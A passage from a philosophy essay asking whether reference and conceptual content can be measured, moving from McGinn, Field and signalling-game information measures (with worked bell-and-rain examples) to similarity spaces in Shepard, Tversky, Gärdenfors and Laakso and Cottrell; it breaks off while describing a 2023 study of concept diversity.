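McGinn accepts that reference may depend on something natural, such as the chain of uses that linked Lara's thoughts to the priestess Nefertoti, but he denies that it could consist in such a chain. To show why, he invents a unit, the "Kripke", equal to one link in a chain and named after Saul Kripke, the philosopher who made these chains central to the theory of names. One chain might then measure 532 Kripkes and another 1,567, and we could work out how many Kripkes a chain covers per hour. If referring to Plato simply were such a chain, it would have a length and a speed, and it would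 consist partly of noises and carbon atoms. McGinn calls this a category mistake.

### All-or-nothing relations in nature

Some natural relations, such as ancestry, have no degrees, which is a problem for this argument. Three births connect Ines's great-grandmother to Ines, and more than a hundred connect Ines to an ancestor from the Bronze Age. The chains differ in length and duration, but neither ancestor is more of an ancestor than the other. Biologists can still explain completely what makes someone an ancestor.

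We can answer the joke about Kripkes with the same example. To be someone's ancestor is to be at the start of a chain of births that leads to them, and this relation contains no carbon atoms even though the chain does. McGinn has shown that reference is not identical to a causal chain, but it could still be the relation of being connected by a suitable one, and that relation has no speed.

Something can also have structure without having an amount. A triangle's shape has no amount, but we can measure it with two ratios and use it to explain why the triangle fits through a hole. McGinn moves quickly from the claim that reference has no magnitude to the claim that it has no empirical depth, but the example of shape shows that these are different claims.

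His argument does count against modelling reference on attraction, which varies in strength. It also leaves the fair challenge of specifying which chains of uses make a name refer. This is harder than specifying which chains of births make someone an ancestor, because on the usual account each speaker must intend to use the name for whatever the previous speaker used it for, and that intention is already about something.

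The answer may also differ between kinds of word. Devitt (1998), in *Reference*, notes that philosophers use "reference" for several relations, including the one between "Socrates" and Socrates and the one between "philosopher" and all philosophers. McGinn himself suspects, in *Anti-Referentialism*, that reference may have no more unity than the moves in chess. His claim that general words apply equally to everything they cover suits "planet" better than "heavy". A 24-kilogram dog might be a borderline case of a heavy dog, while a 60-kilogram mastiff is a clear case. We can say either that "heavy" applies more fully to the mastiff or that the mastiff has more of the property, and we can't choose between these descriptions on grammar alone.

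### Explaining reference by truth

McGinn thinks reference seems so insubstantial because, when we say that the word "planet" is true of Mars, we mean only that the sentence "Mars is a planet" is true. Similarly, "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" being old names for Venus, for "Hesperus" to refer to Phosphorus is, on his view, just for the sentence "Hesperus is identical to Phosphorus" to be true. He takes the truth of sentences as basic and does not explain it in terms of reference. Philosophers call accounts like this deflationary because they leave no underlying nature to discover.

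McGinn counts it as an advantage that this also allows reference to things that do not exist. Sherlock Holmes cannot be at any distance from anyone. But if the sentence "Sherlock Holmes is a brilliant detective" is true, that is enough for the name to refer to a brilliant detective. Many philosophers would say that the sentence is true only in Conan Doyle's stories, in which case the advantage disappears.

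Undiscovered planets cause more trouble because they have no names to put in sentences. We could imagine giving each one a name, but each name would have to refer to the right planet, which is what the account was supposed to explain.

A similar problem arises for people who have only one name for Venus. "Hesperus is identical to Hesperus" is true, but it would be just as true if they used "Hesperus" as a name for Mars. The truth of the sentence therefore does not determine which planet the name refers to. A deflationist can reasonably insist that we mean the sentence as these people actually use it. But then the difference between using a word for Venus and using it for Mars is a fact about them, and we can still ask what that difference consists in.

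### Newton's two masses

Physics provides a case in which reference does not seem to be all or nothing. Relativity theory distinguishes two quantities that Newton did not. An object's proper mass is the same however fast it moves. Its relativistic mass is larger when it moves:

relativistic mass = proper mass / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here v is the object's speed and c is the speed of light. For a cannonball flying at 300 metres per second, the relativistic mass and the proper mass differ by about one part in two trillion. At 87 per cent of the speed of light, the relativistic mass is about twice the proper mass.

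Newton's followers thought that an object's momentum was its mass multiplied by its velocity, and that its mass did not depend on how fast it moved. In relativity theory, relativistic mass fits the first belief and proper mass fits the second, but neither fits both. Hartry Field discussed such cases in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) and, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concluded that "mass" as Newtonians used it does not determinately refer to either quantity but partially refers to both.

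A natural rule for such words is to count a sentence as true if it is true on both readings, false if false on both, and otherwise neither. "This cannonball has more mass than that musket ball" is true on both readings when the two objects are at rest. "An object's mass does not depend on its speed" is true only if "mass" means proper mass, so it is neither true nor false.

Not everyone thinks that "mass" is ambiguous in this way. Rivadulla argues in *The Newtonian limit of relativity theory and the rationality of theory change* that special relativity supports the view that mass is a characteristic property of an object. On that view, Newton seems to have been talking about proper mass. Schurz (2011), in *Structural correspondence, indirect reference, and partial truth*, uses classical and relativistic mass to illustrate a theorem about successive theories. If an older theory and its replacement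 both succeed in some domain, then under certain conditions the expressions responsible for the older theory's success correspond there to expressions in the new one. This could explain why Newtonian calculations work well for cannonballs even if "mass" had no single referent.

If Field is right, McGinn's claim that words either refer or don't is too simple. But partial reference doesn't come in measurable amounts, since nothing in the case makes "mass" refer 60 per cent to one quantity and 40 per cent to the other. We might say that the word became more determinate when physicists began to distinguish the two. That would let us order its earlier and later uses by determinacy, as scratching lets us order minerals by hardness, but it wouldn't give us a unit.

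### Information as a candidate

Information does have a unit. In 1948 the engineer Claude Shannon published a mathematical theory of communication. As Isaac (2018) describes it, Shannon asked how much redundancy a channel needs to keep uncertainty about a message below an acceptable level. He measured the uncertainty of a source by its entropy, an average over the symbols it might produce:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

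Each p is the probability of one symbol. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If it rains on one day in five, the entropy of the weather is lower, about 0.72 bits, because a guess that the day will be dry is usually right.

Entropy depends only on probabilities, so it is roughly the same for a coin toss and the sex of a baby. Many information theorists have concluded that their subject has nothing to do with meaning. Carl Bergstrom and Martin Rosvall write that, to these theorists, the codebook linking signals to what they stand for is "as interesting as a phonebook is to sociologists".

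Fred Dretske thought that a theory of meaning could nevertheless start from information. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), he proposed that a signal carries the information that something is the case if the signal makes certain what would otherwise have been uncertain. Smoke carries the information that there is a fire only if the probability of a fire, given the smoke, is exactly 1. Adams, in *The Informational Turn in Philosophy*, counts the move from information to meaning among the major philosophical successes of the late twentieth century.

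A probability of 1 is a severe demand, since there could be smoke without fire. Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, recounts Dretske's two main reasons for it. First, a signal that carries the information that the dog is wet and the information that it is heavy should also carry the information that it is wet and heavy. If the required probability were only 0.95, two independent facts could each just meet it, but their combination would have a probability of about 0.90 and would not. Second, Dretske wanted information to survive being passed on. If an alarm carries the information that there is smoke, and the smoke carries the information that there is a fire, the alarm should also carry the information that there is a fire. With a threshold of 0.95, this can fail after a single step, because the uncertainty in each link can accumulate.

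These are good reasons for a theory of knowledge, but they make Dretske's standard hard to apply in practice, because almost no real signal rules out every alternative. The standard also leaves little use for amounts, since a signal either carries a given piece of information or does not.

### How much a bell changes the chance of rain

In a draft of his book *Signals*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2008) drops the demand for certainty and measures the information in a signal by how far it changes probabilities. He applies this measure to a game that David Lewis invented in 1969. A sender sees which state the world is in and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act, and both gain if the act suits the state. Lewis assumed that the players were rational, but Skyrms shows that natural selection or simple trial and error can also produce a working signalling system,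 even among bacteria.

Suppose Ines works in a basement, and a colleague upstairs rings a bell when the weather looks bad. It rains on 20 per cent of days. The colleague rings on 90 per cent of rainy days and 10 per cent of dry ones. Out of 100 typical days, 20 are rainy, and the bell rings on 18 of them. It also rings on 8 of the 80 dry days. So the bell rings on 26 days, and it rains on 18 of them, or 69 per cent.

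Calcott, Griffiths and Pocheville, in *Signals that make a Difference*, set out Skyrms's measures for a single state, a single signal and a whole channel. For a single state, we divide its probability after the signal by its probability before and take the logarithm to base 2:

change in bits = log₂(probability given the bell / probability before the bell)

| State | Before the bell | After the bell | Change in bits |
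|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.20 | 0.69 | +1.79 |
| Dry | 0.80 | 0.31 | −1.38 |

Rain has become about three and a half times as probable, and dry weather less than half as probable. To find how much information the bell carries about the weather as a whole, we average the two changes, weighting each by the new probability of its state. This gives about 0.82 bits.

Silence also carries information. It rains on only two of the 74 days without a bell, and the same calculation gives about 0.20 bits for silence. Averaging over all the days gives 0.36 bits for the channel, which is about half of the 0.72 bits of uncertainty Ines began with.

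These numbers behave much as a magnitude should. Using natural logarithms instead of base 2 turns 0.82 bits into 0.57 "nats". This multiplies every value by the same constant, so ratios of amounts stay the same, as they do for weights. The changes also add up. Suppose a second colleague rings a bell just as reliably, and the two colleagues' mistakes are independent. When both bells ring, the probability of rain rises from 0.69 to 0.95, which adds another 0.46 bits. The total, 2.25 bits, equals the change from 0.20 to 0.95 calculated in one step.

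But the second bell adds only 0.46 bits about rain, while the first added 1.79. The amount depends on how probable rain already was. In a rainy season, when it rains on 80 per cent of days, a single bell provides only 0.20 bits about the weather instead of 0.82. Yet it would be strange to say that the bell means less than it did in the dry season, or that it means something else. Ines can hear it as the same warning all year. So even if the bell has a meaning, the number of bits is not the amount of meaning in it.

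### What the bits leave out

The amount of information in a signal does not identify what the signal is about. A second bell that rang for visitors with the same frequencies would also provide 0.82 bits. Skyrms allows for this by distinguishing the quantity of information in a signal from its informational content, and *The flow of information in signaling games* defines both. The content is the whole list of changes, here ⟨+1.79, −1.38⟩ for rain and dry weather. The signs show that the bell makes rain more probable and dry weather less probable.

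However, the list covers only the states we chose to include. Suppose the colleague rings whenever there are dark clouds, and only then. There are dark clouds on 26 per cent of days, so the bell raises their probability from 0.26 to 1, a gain of 1.94 bits. This is more than the 1.79 bits it provides about rain. By Dretske's standard, too, the bell carries the information that there are dark clouds, but not that it is raining. If we wanted the bell to mean rain, we could not identify its meaning by looking for the state about which it provides the most information.

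Information is also symmetrical. Over all the days, the bell and the weather carry 0.36 bits about each other, but the rain is not about the bell. In this respect, information is less like aboutness than like gravity, since the Earth and Bruno pull on each other equally hard.

A signal can also carry information without having an effect. Calcott and colleagues illustrate this with Paul Revere's warning system from the American Revolution. A sexton watched the British army and hung one lantern in a church steeple if it came by land and two if it came by sea. If the two routes were equally likely, the lanterns carried 1 bit about which warning Revere would give. If the sender also produced a second signal that always matched the first but never reached the receiver, this idle copy would carry the same 1 bit about what the receiver would do. Someone spying on the system could learn as much from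 the copy, but the copy would not help to explain the receiver's behaviour. Calcott and colleagues therefore propose measuring how much control a signal has over acts, which requires knowing what would happen if somebody changed the signal. This measure looks more promising than correlation for a theory of content that must help to explain behaviour.

Even perfect control would not be enough. Skyrms describes a sender and receiver who miscoordinate, so that the receiver always does the wrong thing. If Ines took her umbrella only when the bell was silent, the bell would carry as many bits about the weather and control her behaviour just as well, but she would get wet.

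### Can a signal be false?

It is dry on 8 of the 26 days when the bell rings. A change of +1.79 bits gives us no basis for calling the bell wrong on those days, as we would like to, because the change is neither true nor false and is the same on rainy and dry days.

Skyrms says that a signal also has propositional content, the sort that a that-clause expresses, when it reduces the probability of some state to zero. Its content is that one of the remaining states obtains. Birch shows that such content can never be false. If a bell means that it is raining, the probability of dry weather given the bell must be zero. Skyrms identifies these probabilities with actual frequencies, so the bell must never ring on a dry day. A single mistaken ring would raise that probability above zero, and the bell would lose its content rather than have false content.

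Vervet monkeys' alarm calls show why this gap matters. The monkeys have different calls for eagles, leopards and snakes, and they sometimes give the leopard call when they see a cheetah. If misrepresentation is impossible, we have to say that the call means "leopard or cheetah" and is never wrong.

Birch solves this by looking at the information the signal would carry under better conditions. He considers the nearest "separating equilibrium", a stable arrangement in which each state has its own signal. In the bell's case, the colleague would always ring for rain and never for dry weather. The bell would then guarantee rain, so it means rain even now, and it is false on 8 days in 100.

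Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, object that the nearest arrangement can be the wrong guide to what a signal means. In a version of their example adapted to monkeys, the monkeys use one call for both eagles and leopards, and two others, B and C, for snakes, with B slightly less common than C. Monkeys who hear the shared call flee from eagles slightly more often than from leopards. The smallest change that would give each predator its own call would reassign B to leopards. Birch would then have to say that B already means "leopard", although no monkey has ever given it for a leopard. The counterexample is convincing because the behaviour of both callers and hearers connects B with snakes.

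Skyrms and Barrett instead take a signal's content from situations in which sender and receiver have a common interest. Capuchin monkeys, for instance, sometimes give alarm calls when there is no predator, so that others will flee and leave their bananas behind. In the experiments that Skyrms and Barrett describe, nearly all the deceivers were subordinate monkeys stealing from dominant ones. Their calls frightened nearby dominant monkeys about 40 per cent of the time. The call means danger because monkeys use it that way when they want each other to escape, and the thieves exploit this meaning.

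This explains lies better than honest mistakes. Ines and her colleague have the same interests, but the bell is still sometimes wrong. Skyrms and Barrett can treat such errors as small departures from a perfect arrangement and take the content from that arrangement. In *Models, Information and Meaning*, Artiga objects that their approach still rules out error once partners with common interests reach equilibrium. Artiga sees no reason why shared interests should make people infallible.

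### Content from benefits

In *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) keep informational content and add what they call functional content. They simplify informational content by listing the probabilities after the signal instead of the changes in those probabilities. For the bell, the list is ⟨0.69, 0.31⟩. Functional content depends on which states make it worthwhile for sender and receiver to keep using the signal as they do.

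To calculate the bell's functional content, suppose Ines and her colleague each score 1 point when she has an umbrella on a rainy day or no umbrella on a dry day, and 0 otherwise. Without a bell, her best policy would be never to carry an umbrella, which would earn each of them a baseline of 0.8 points a day on average. When the bell rings, she takes her umbrella, so they each score 1 if it is raining, which is above the baseline, and 0 if it is dry, which is below it. Only rain therefore helps to keep the practice going, and the bell's functional content is ⟨1, 0⟩, or "rain". If it rings on a dry day, it is false, but it does not have to guarantee rain to have this content. Using the bell earns them each 0.9 points a day on average, so they have a reason to keep using it despite the mistakes.

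When several states qualify, Shea and colleagues multiply the probability of each state, given the signal, by how far the payoff in that state exceeds the baseline, then scale the products to add up to 1. Suppose that when monkeys give a certain call, there is a snake 80 per cent of the time and a wild dog 20 per cent of the time, and that fleeing gives caller and hearers a payoff 10 units above the baseline if there is a snake and 5 if there is a dog. The products are 8 and 1, so the functional content is ⟨0.89, 0.11⟩.

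This relation between a signal and the world has degrees, but McGinn can keep his view by saying that the degrees belong to what reference depends on, not to reference itself. Nobody would say that the call is 89 per cent about snakes, and when Shea and colleagues put the content into words, they drop the weights and call it "snake or wild dog". Still, the example shows how natural facts that vary by degree could support an all-or-nothing report.

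Their approach also distinguishes lying from withholding information. In one of their models, males of high or low quality can send a costly signal, and females benefit only from mating with high-quality males. At one equilibrium, half the males who send the signal are of low quality, and females accept half of the senders. A sender is equally likely to be of either quality, so the signal has no propositional content in Skyrms's sense. But only high-quality males make the practice worthwhile for both sexes, so its functional content is "high-quality male". A low-quality male who sends the signal and succeeds in mating has deceived the female, and one who fails has tried to deceive her. A sender who uses one signal for two states, so that the receiver cannot tell them apart, is only withholding information, though Skyrms had classed a case like this as deception.

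Using a baseline has an awkward consequence, however. Another of their examples has three equally likely states but only two signals. One signal covers states 1 and 2, and leads to an act worth 7 in state 1 and 4 in state 2. The baseline is also 4, so state 2 does not count, and the signal means "state 1". If the act were worth 4.1 in state 2, the signal would mean "state 1 or state 2". This signal, sent in state 2, would therefore be false with a payoff of 4 and true with 4.1, although everyone would behave the same way. Dropping the weights makes this worse, since with a payoff of 4.1 state 2 has a weight of only about 0.03.

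Shea and colleagues present their definition as a first attempt, and regard both kinds of content as simple relatives or precursors of the content of human thought. Later writers disagree about whether to build on it. According to Artiga, Birch and Martínez, in *The Meaning of Biological Signals*, Godfrey-Smith argued in 2020 that functional content handles deception better than Birch's proposal or Skyrms and Barrett's. Mann (2018) also favours a functional approach, as the best interpretation of recent work that uses communication theory in microbiology and cognitive science. Others, including Skyrms and Barrett, prefer to avoid functions and use only information and the structure of the game.

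### Who chooses the states?

All these calculations begin with a list of states. Birch admits that his account needs the right list and does not supply one, and Artiga bases his case against identifying meaning with information mainly on this problem. A model of vervet calls might include eagles, leopards and snakes, but it could equally well include feathers, spotted fur and scaly skin, or distinguish near snakes from distant ones. The calls would then carry different information. If the modeller is free to choose the states, what a call means depends on the modeller, even though monkeys used these calls long before anyone modelled them. If a principle determines the choice, such as including only states that affect the monkeys' survival, Artiga thinks that principle is already a theory of meaning, and the measure of information merely relies on it.

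Artiga directs this argument mainly at informational content, but functional content has a similar problem. Suppose we classify Ines's days by whether there are dark clouds instead of by whether it rains. When there are dark clouds, taking an umbrella earns 0.69 points on average, below the baseline of 0.8. On this classification the bell has no functional content, even though it still raises her average score to 0.9.

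Artiga thinks the models can still be useful. He compares them to a hydraulic computer built by Bill Phillips, in which water flowed between tanks labelled with parts of the British economy. The water obeyed equations that economists thought applied to money, so they could learn about the economy by watching it, without inferring that money was water. Similarly, bits may track important features of meaning without being what meaning is. This seems right for the bell. Its 0.82 bits are a real feature of the arrangement and help to explain why Ines does better with the bell than without it, but something else has to determine that the bell is about rain.

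Another gap between signals and concepts is that the numbers for the bell belong to the whole signal, while Ines's concept RAIN is a part of many different thoughts. A signal is compositional if the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of its parts. LaCroix (2022), in *Information and Meaning in the Evolution of Compositional Signals*, argues from the standard way of measuring informational content that syntax alone cannot make signals in these games compositional. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) identifies a related problem for receivers in the usual models. Even when senders combine simple signals systematically, receivers learn each combination as a unit, so a receiver that loses the information from one part loses the information from the others too. The paper constructs two kinds of receiver that avoid this, one that learns only from the simple parts and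 one that learns from all the available information. Either kind could forget what "heavy" meant and still understand "rain" in "heavy rain".

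## Can the similarity of concepts be measured as a distance?

Bits measure how much a signal changes probabilities, not how close two meanings are. Most people would agree that DOG is closer in meaning to WOLF than to TEAPOT, although they could not say how much meaning each concept has. This would make sense if content were like the shape of a triangle, which has no amount. But which triangles came out most alike depended on which of two correct sets of coordinates was used. Psychologists try to avoid this problem by first asking people how similar things are, and then looking for coordinates that fit the answers.

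### From judgements to a map

Suppose Ines rates how different some animals are. She gives dogs and wolves a 3, wolves and foxes a 4, and dogs and foxes a 5. We can map her ratings by drawing a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 centimetres and labelling each corner with an animal. Most sets of three ratings will make a triangle, so adding cats is a better test. Once we know how far CAT is from DOG and from WOLF, there are at most two places on the page where it could go, and its distance from FOX has to match one of them. With ten animals, Ines would give 45 ratings, and a flat map would have to account for all of them with 20 coordinates.

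Multidimensional scaling is a family of procedures for drawing such maps. A computer typically starts with the points in arbitrary positions and moves them until the distances fit the ratings as well as possible. In 1962 the psychologist Roger Shepard published a version that uses only the order of the ratings. If Ines rates one pair as more different than another, the points for that pair must be further apart on the map, but not by any particular amount. Shepard's version partly answers Michell's objection that psychologists treat ordinal ratings as quantities. With many items, the order alone fixes the map quite closely. Ten animals have 45 distances between them, which can be compared two at a time in 990 ways, and moving one point usually makes some of these comparisons disagree with the ratings.

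Four things that are all equally different from each other do not fit on a flat map, because no four points on a plane are all the same distance apart. They fit in three dimensions, as the corners of a pyramid with triangular faces. Adding dimensions makes any ratings easier to fit, so a researcher has to decide when another dimension is no longer worth adding.

We can rotate, flip, move or enlarge the finished map without changing what we learn from it about Ines. Fleming and Shea (2024) write that the distances between stimuli matter for a psychological space, rather than absolute quantities. They add that researchers can make the same kind of table from objective features of the stimuli, such as their contrast, and that perceived similarity need not match objective similarity.

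Distances on any such map obey three rules. Everything is at zero distance from itself. The distance from x to y is the same as the distance from y to x. And going from x to z directly is never longer than going by way of y, a rule that mathematicians call the triangle inequality:

d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z)

If people's judgements of similarity break these rules, no map can represent them exactly.

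### Concepts as regions

Multidimensional scaling finds positions but does not interpret the directions on the map. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors starts from directions that already have a meaning. His conceptual spaces consist of "quality dimensions" such as pitch, temperature and weight, which correspond to the ways in which things strike us as similar or different. Gärdenfors (1995), in *Meanings as Conceptual Structures*, says that we must determine the structure of these dimensions by experiments on perception and not simply copy it from physics. *Representing actions and functional properties in conceptual spaces* notes, for example, that Newton's distinction between weight and mass has hardly any counterpart in perception. Weight forms a line that starts at zero. Colour has three dimensions: hue, saturation (from grey to vivid) and brightness. Hue runs in a circle from red through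 yellow, green and blue back to red, so two hues can be opposites in a way that two weights cannot.

Gärdenfors proposes that natural concepts, the ones we could learn without verbal descriptions, are convex regions of such a space. A region is convex if it contains everything between any two of its points. If two shades both count as red, every shade between them should too. The claim is testable, and the evidence Gärdenfors cites, from colour words in several languages and the vowels of American English, supports it. Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, explain how the claim excludes artificial concepts such as Nelson Goodman's "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain time if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. The region for "grue" jumps from green to blue at that time, so it is not convex.

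The theory also explains why people regard robins as more typical birds than penguins. Robins lie nearer to the prototype, which is the centre of the BIRD region. Prototypes are only one kind of knowledge that people store about birds, but they provide a simple way to divide a space, by assigning each item to the nearest prototype. If we measure distance in a straight line, the resulting regions are always convex.

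Suppose the prototypical cup is at (0, 0) and the prototypical bowl is at (3, 3). The first coordinate is how much wider a vessel is than the prototypical cup, and the second is how much shallower. Ines has a vessel at (2, 0), which is wider than the prototypical cup but just as deep. Its distance from the cup is 2, and its distance from the bowl is √(1² + 3²), or about 3.16, so she should call it a cup. Now suppose she cares much more about width than depth. We can represent this by multiplying the first coordinate by 3 and dividing the second by 5, which moves the bowl to (9, 0.6) and the vessel to (6, 0).

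| Weights | Distance from cup | Distance from bowl | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.00 | 3.16 | Cup |
| First axis × 3, second axis ÷ 5 | 6.00 | 3.06 | Bowl |

The boundary between cups and bowls also moves. With equal weights it runs diagonally between the two prototypes, but with the new weights it depends almost entirely on width, even though the vessel and the prototypes have not changed. So we cannot say how similar two things are for someone until we know how much each dimension counts for that person on that occasion.

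Gärdenfors makes the weights part of the concept. His later definition, which Scholz and Vosgerau quote, includes a "prominence assignment to the domains". They also press a worry he raised himself in 1990, that since scientists choose which space to use, perhaps anyone could choose a space in which a favourite concept, even CAT-OR-ELECTRON, counts as natural. Gärdenfors relies on evolution to limit the choice, since creatures whose concepts did not work in their environment would have died out. Scholz and Vosgerau think this does not connect the spaces closely enough with the real world, and that the theory cannot distinguish natural kinds from fictional ones.

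The worry is less serious if we only want to measure Ines's concepts, because her judgements limit which spaces will fit. But UNICORN could then be as compact a region as HORSE, so the map describes how she sorts things without showing which of them exist.

### Shepard's law

Distances on these maps turn out to predict something. A pigeon that has learned to peck at a light of one colour will also peck, less often, at lights of similar colours, which psychologists call generalisation. If we plot the pecking against a physical difference such as wavelength, the curve falls steeply in some parts of the spectrum and gently in others. In 1987 Shepard took twelve sets of results, from people as well as pigeons, on such things as circles of different sizes, colours and speech sounds. He plotted generalisation against the distances that he obtained from multidimensional scaling, and all the curves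 had roughly the same shape:

generalisation = e^(−kd)

Here d is the distance and k depends on the unit. If k is 1, generalisation falls to 37 per cent at a distance of 1, 14 per cent at 2 and 5 per cent at 3, so each further unit reduces it by the same proportion.

Shepard also explained why we should expect such a curve. Suppose a bird eats a berry and falls ill. Similar berries are probably harmful too, but the bird can't know how large the region of harmful berries is. A berry very like the first falls inside almost any region that contains the first, while a very different berry falls inside only the largest regions. If we average over the region's possible sizes, the chance that a new berry is harmful falls with distance, roughly following this curve.

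Shepard calculated the distances from the same responses that the curve describes, so his law is a less independent check than a second thermometer would be. But his procedure assumed only that generalisation falls as distance grows, which did not guarantee an exponential curve or the same curve for circles and colours. A more serious limit is that his stimuli were sights and sounds, so the law may not hold for abstract concepts like JUSTICE.

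### Tversky's countries

In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky argued that similarity often does not behave like a distance, because a distance is the same in both directions and judgements of similarity can depend on which item comes first. When he asked 69 people to choose between "North Korea is similar to China" and "China is similar to North Korea", 66 preferred the first. For all 21 pairs of countries he used, most people preferred to compare the less prominent country to the more prominent one. This might be only a matter of style, so Tversky also had two groups of 77 people rate the similarity of the same pairs from 1 to 20, with the countries in opposite orders. The average rating was higher when the less prominent country came first.

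Tversky challenged the triangle inequality with an example instead of an experiment. Jamaica was similar to Cuba because both are Caribbean islands, and Cuba was similar to the Soviet Union because both had communist governments, but Jamaica and the Soviet Union were not similar at all. If dissimilarity were a distance, Jamaica and the Soviet Union could not be very far apart, since both were close to Cuba.

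He also found that similarity depends on what else is on offer. He asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria, and changed only one of the three:

| First set | Chosen by | Second set | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 49% | Sweden | 14% |
| Hungary | 36% | Hungary | 60% |
| Poland | 15% | Norway | 26% |

More people chose Sweden than Hungary from the first set, but more chose Hungary from the second. Part of the reason could be that some people who would have chosen Sweden chose Norway instead, but this does not explain everything. If each person had a fixed map, anyone who chose Hungary from the second set would have Hungary closer to Austria than Sweden is, and would have chosen either Hungary or Poland from the first. Only 51 per cent did so, yet 60 per cent chose Hungary from the second set. A gap of nine points in one case could be chance, but Tversky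 found the same tendency across many matched sets. He thought that people give more weight to whatever divides the options into groups. Politics separates Poland and Hungary from Sweden and Austria when Poland is in the set, and geography separates the Scandinavian countries from the other two when Norway replaces it.

Tversky replaced distances with lists of features. In his model, the similarity of a to b increases with the features they share and decreases with the features that only one of them has:

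similarity of a to b = θ × (shared) − α × (only a) − β × (only b)

If α is larger than β, the features of the thing we are comparing count for more than those of the thing we compare it to. Suppose people know one feature that only North Korea has, five that only China has, and four that both countries have. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of North Korea to China is 4 − 0.8 − 1, or 2.2. The similarity of China to North Korea is 4 − 4 − 0.2, or −0.2.

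Defenders of distance reply that context changes the weights, as it did with the cup and the bowl. For example, Jamaica could be at (0, 0), Cuba at (1, 10) and the Soviet Union at (10, 10), where the first number is geographical and the second political. People think about geography when they compare Jamaica with Cuba, so the distance is 1. They think about politics when they compare Cuba with the Soviet Union, so the distance is 0. Jamaica and the Soviet Union are 10 apart in both respects. Each comparison uses a genuine distance, but no single map contains all three distances.

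If the weights could change freely with every question, however, distances would explain nothing, because they could be made to fit almost any judgements. In 1986, Robert Nosofsky found a way to check the weights. Two people learned to identify 16 semicircles that differed in size and in the angle of a line inside them, and he made a map of the figures from each person's mistakes. They then sorted the same figures into two categories. Nosofsky could predict how each person would sort them by stretching and shrinking the axes of that person's map, and the weights tended to favour the dimensions useful for the task.

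A weighted distance is still the same in both directions, so weighting does not explain why people would rather compare North Korea to China than China to North Korea. Nosofsky later suggested that many such asymmetries come from a bias towards particular items, such as a country that comes to mind easily, rather than from the relation between the items. If so, judgements of similarity combine a distance with these biases. Similarity is also more like weight than mass, because it has a definite value only once we specify the circumstances.

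### Distances inside a network

The philosopher Paul Churchland looked for distances in the thinker's neural activity instead of in people's answers. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, each active to some degree. If a layer has three units, their activity levels give three coordinates, so each state of the layer is a point in a three-dimensional "state space". Churchland proposed that the content of a state depends on its position in this space, and that nearby points have similar contents. In his simplified example of a network that recognises faces, each face has a position on three dimensions, but he thought our own space for faces probably has at least twenty.

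In a 1992 book, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that this explains similarity only within one space. To compare Ines's concepts with her neighbour's, we would have to know that their spaces have the same dimensions, and therefore that the dimensions have the same meanings, but sameness of meaning was what we wanted to explain. *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore 1999) gives the example of someone who thinks that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and someone who has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's NEBRASKA has a position on a dimension that the second person's space lacks, and we can't work out from the geometry how similar this makes their concepts. People with the same dimensions may also weight them differently. One person may think that being well read matters for philosophers but hardly for engineers, while another thinks the opposite.

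Laakso and Cottrell (1998) answered in *How Can I Know What You Think?* that the two spaces need not have the same dimensions. We can calculate the distances between points within each space and correlate the two sets of distances. If the distances between three colour samples are 3, 4 and 5 in one network and 6, 8 and 10 in another, the correlation is 1, even if one network has three units and the other has ten.

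Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The networks received the samples in four different codes, which Laakso and Cottrell likened to the sense organs of different species. The first code gave the intensity of the light at 12 wavelengths as decimals, the second gave these intensities in binary digits, and the third spread each intensity over five units. The fourth gave only the sample's number in a list arranged by colour. Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks on each code, all with three units in the middle layer. They recorded the activity that each sample produced in that layer, then compared the distances between these activity patterns across networks.

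Networks with the same code but different starting points had correlations above 0.87. Networks with different codes for the light had correlations above 0.8, and the networks that received list numbers matched the others less well. In a second experiment, the middle layer had between one and ten units. Networks with one or two failed to learn the task, but those with three to ten arranged the colours in nearly the same way, with an average correlation of 0.93 among networks that shared a code. For the light intensities, the correlation between the middle layer and the input was only 0.23, so the networks were not just copying their inputs.

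These results show that we can compare spaces with different numbers of dimensions. They are weaker evidence that creatures with different senses would arrive at the same space. The three codes for the light were already similar before training, with correlations from about 0.6 to nearly 1. The list numbers were a different kind of code, and in the second experiment the networks trained on them had a correlation of only about 0.3 with those trained on light intensities. Laakso and Cottrell think the correlation was probably low because they trained these networks for less time. In a fuller paper in 2000, they compared the order of the distances instead of their sizes, and again found that networks with at least three middle units arranged the colours similarly. Townsend (2023) extended the method to networks with more varied settings, to test several theories of how structure in a network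 can represent something.

Fodor and Lepore replied that this answers a different question. The dimensions of the spaces Laakso and Cottrell compared are units in a network, while the dimensions of a semantic space are properties such as hardness. Suppose Ines places rocks only by hardness, colour and weight. Her neighbour agrees about all three, but also thinks that rocks are much more animate than turtles and at least as abstract as the natural numbers. Ines's space fits inside her neighbour's, yet it would be odd to say they have similar concepts of a rock.

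This example counts against Churchland's suggestion that we can compare two spaces by finding the smaller one inside the larger. It is a weaker objection to Laakso and Cottrell's method, because the extra dimensions would move the neighbour's ROCK away from BRICK and closer to living things, which would lower the correlation between the two sets of distances. But Fodor and Lepore are right that a measure of similarity between patterns of activity does not necessarily measure similarity between contents.

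### How many concepts of a finch are there?

Distances also let researchers ask how many versions of a concept exist in a population. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,799 people in the United States and gave each a single target, either one of ten animals or one of ten politicians. Someone whose target was the finch answered 36 questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Each question appeared twice, and people gave the same answer both times in 88 per cent of cases.

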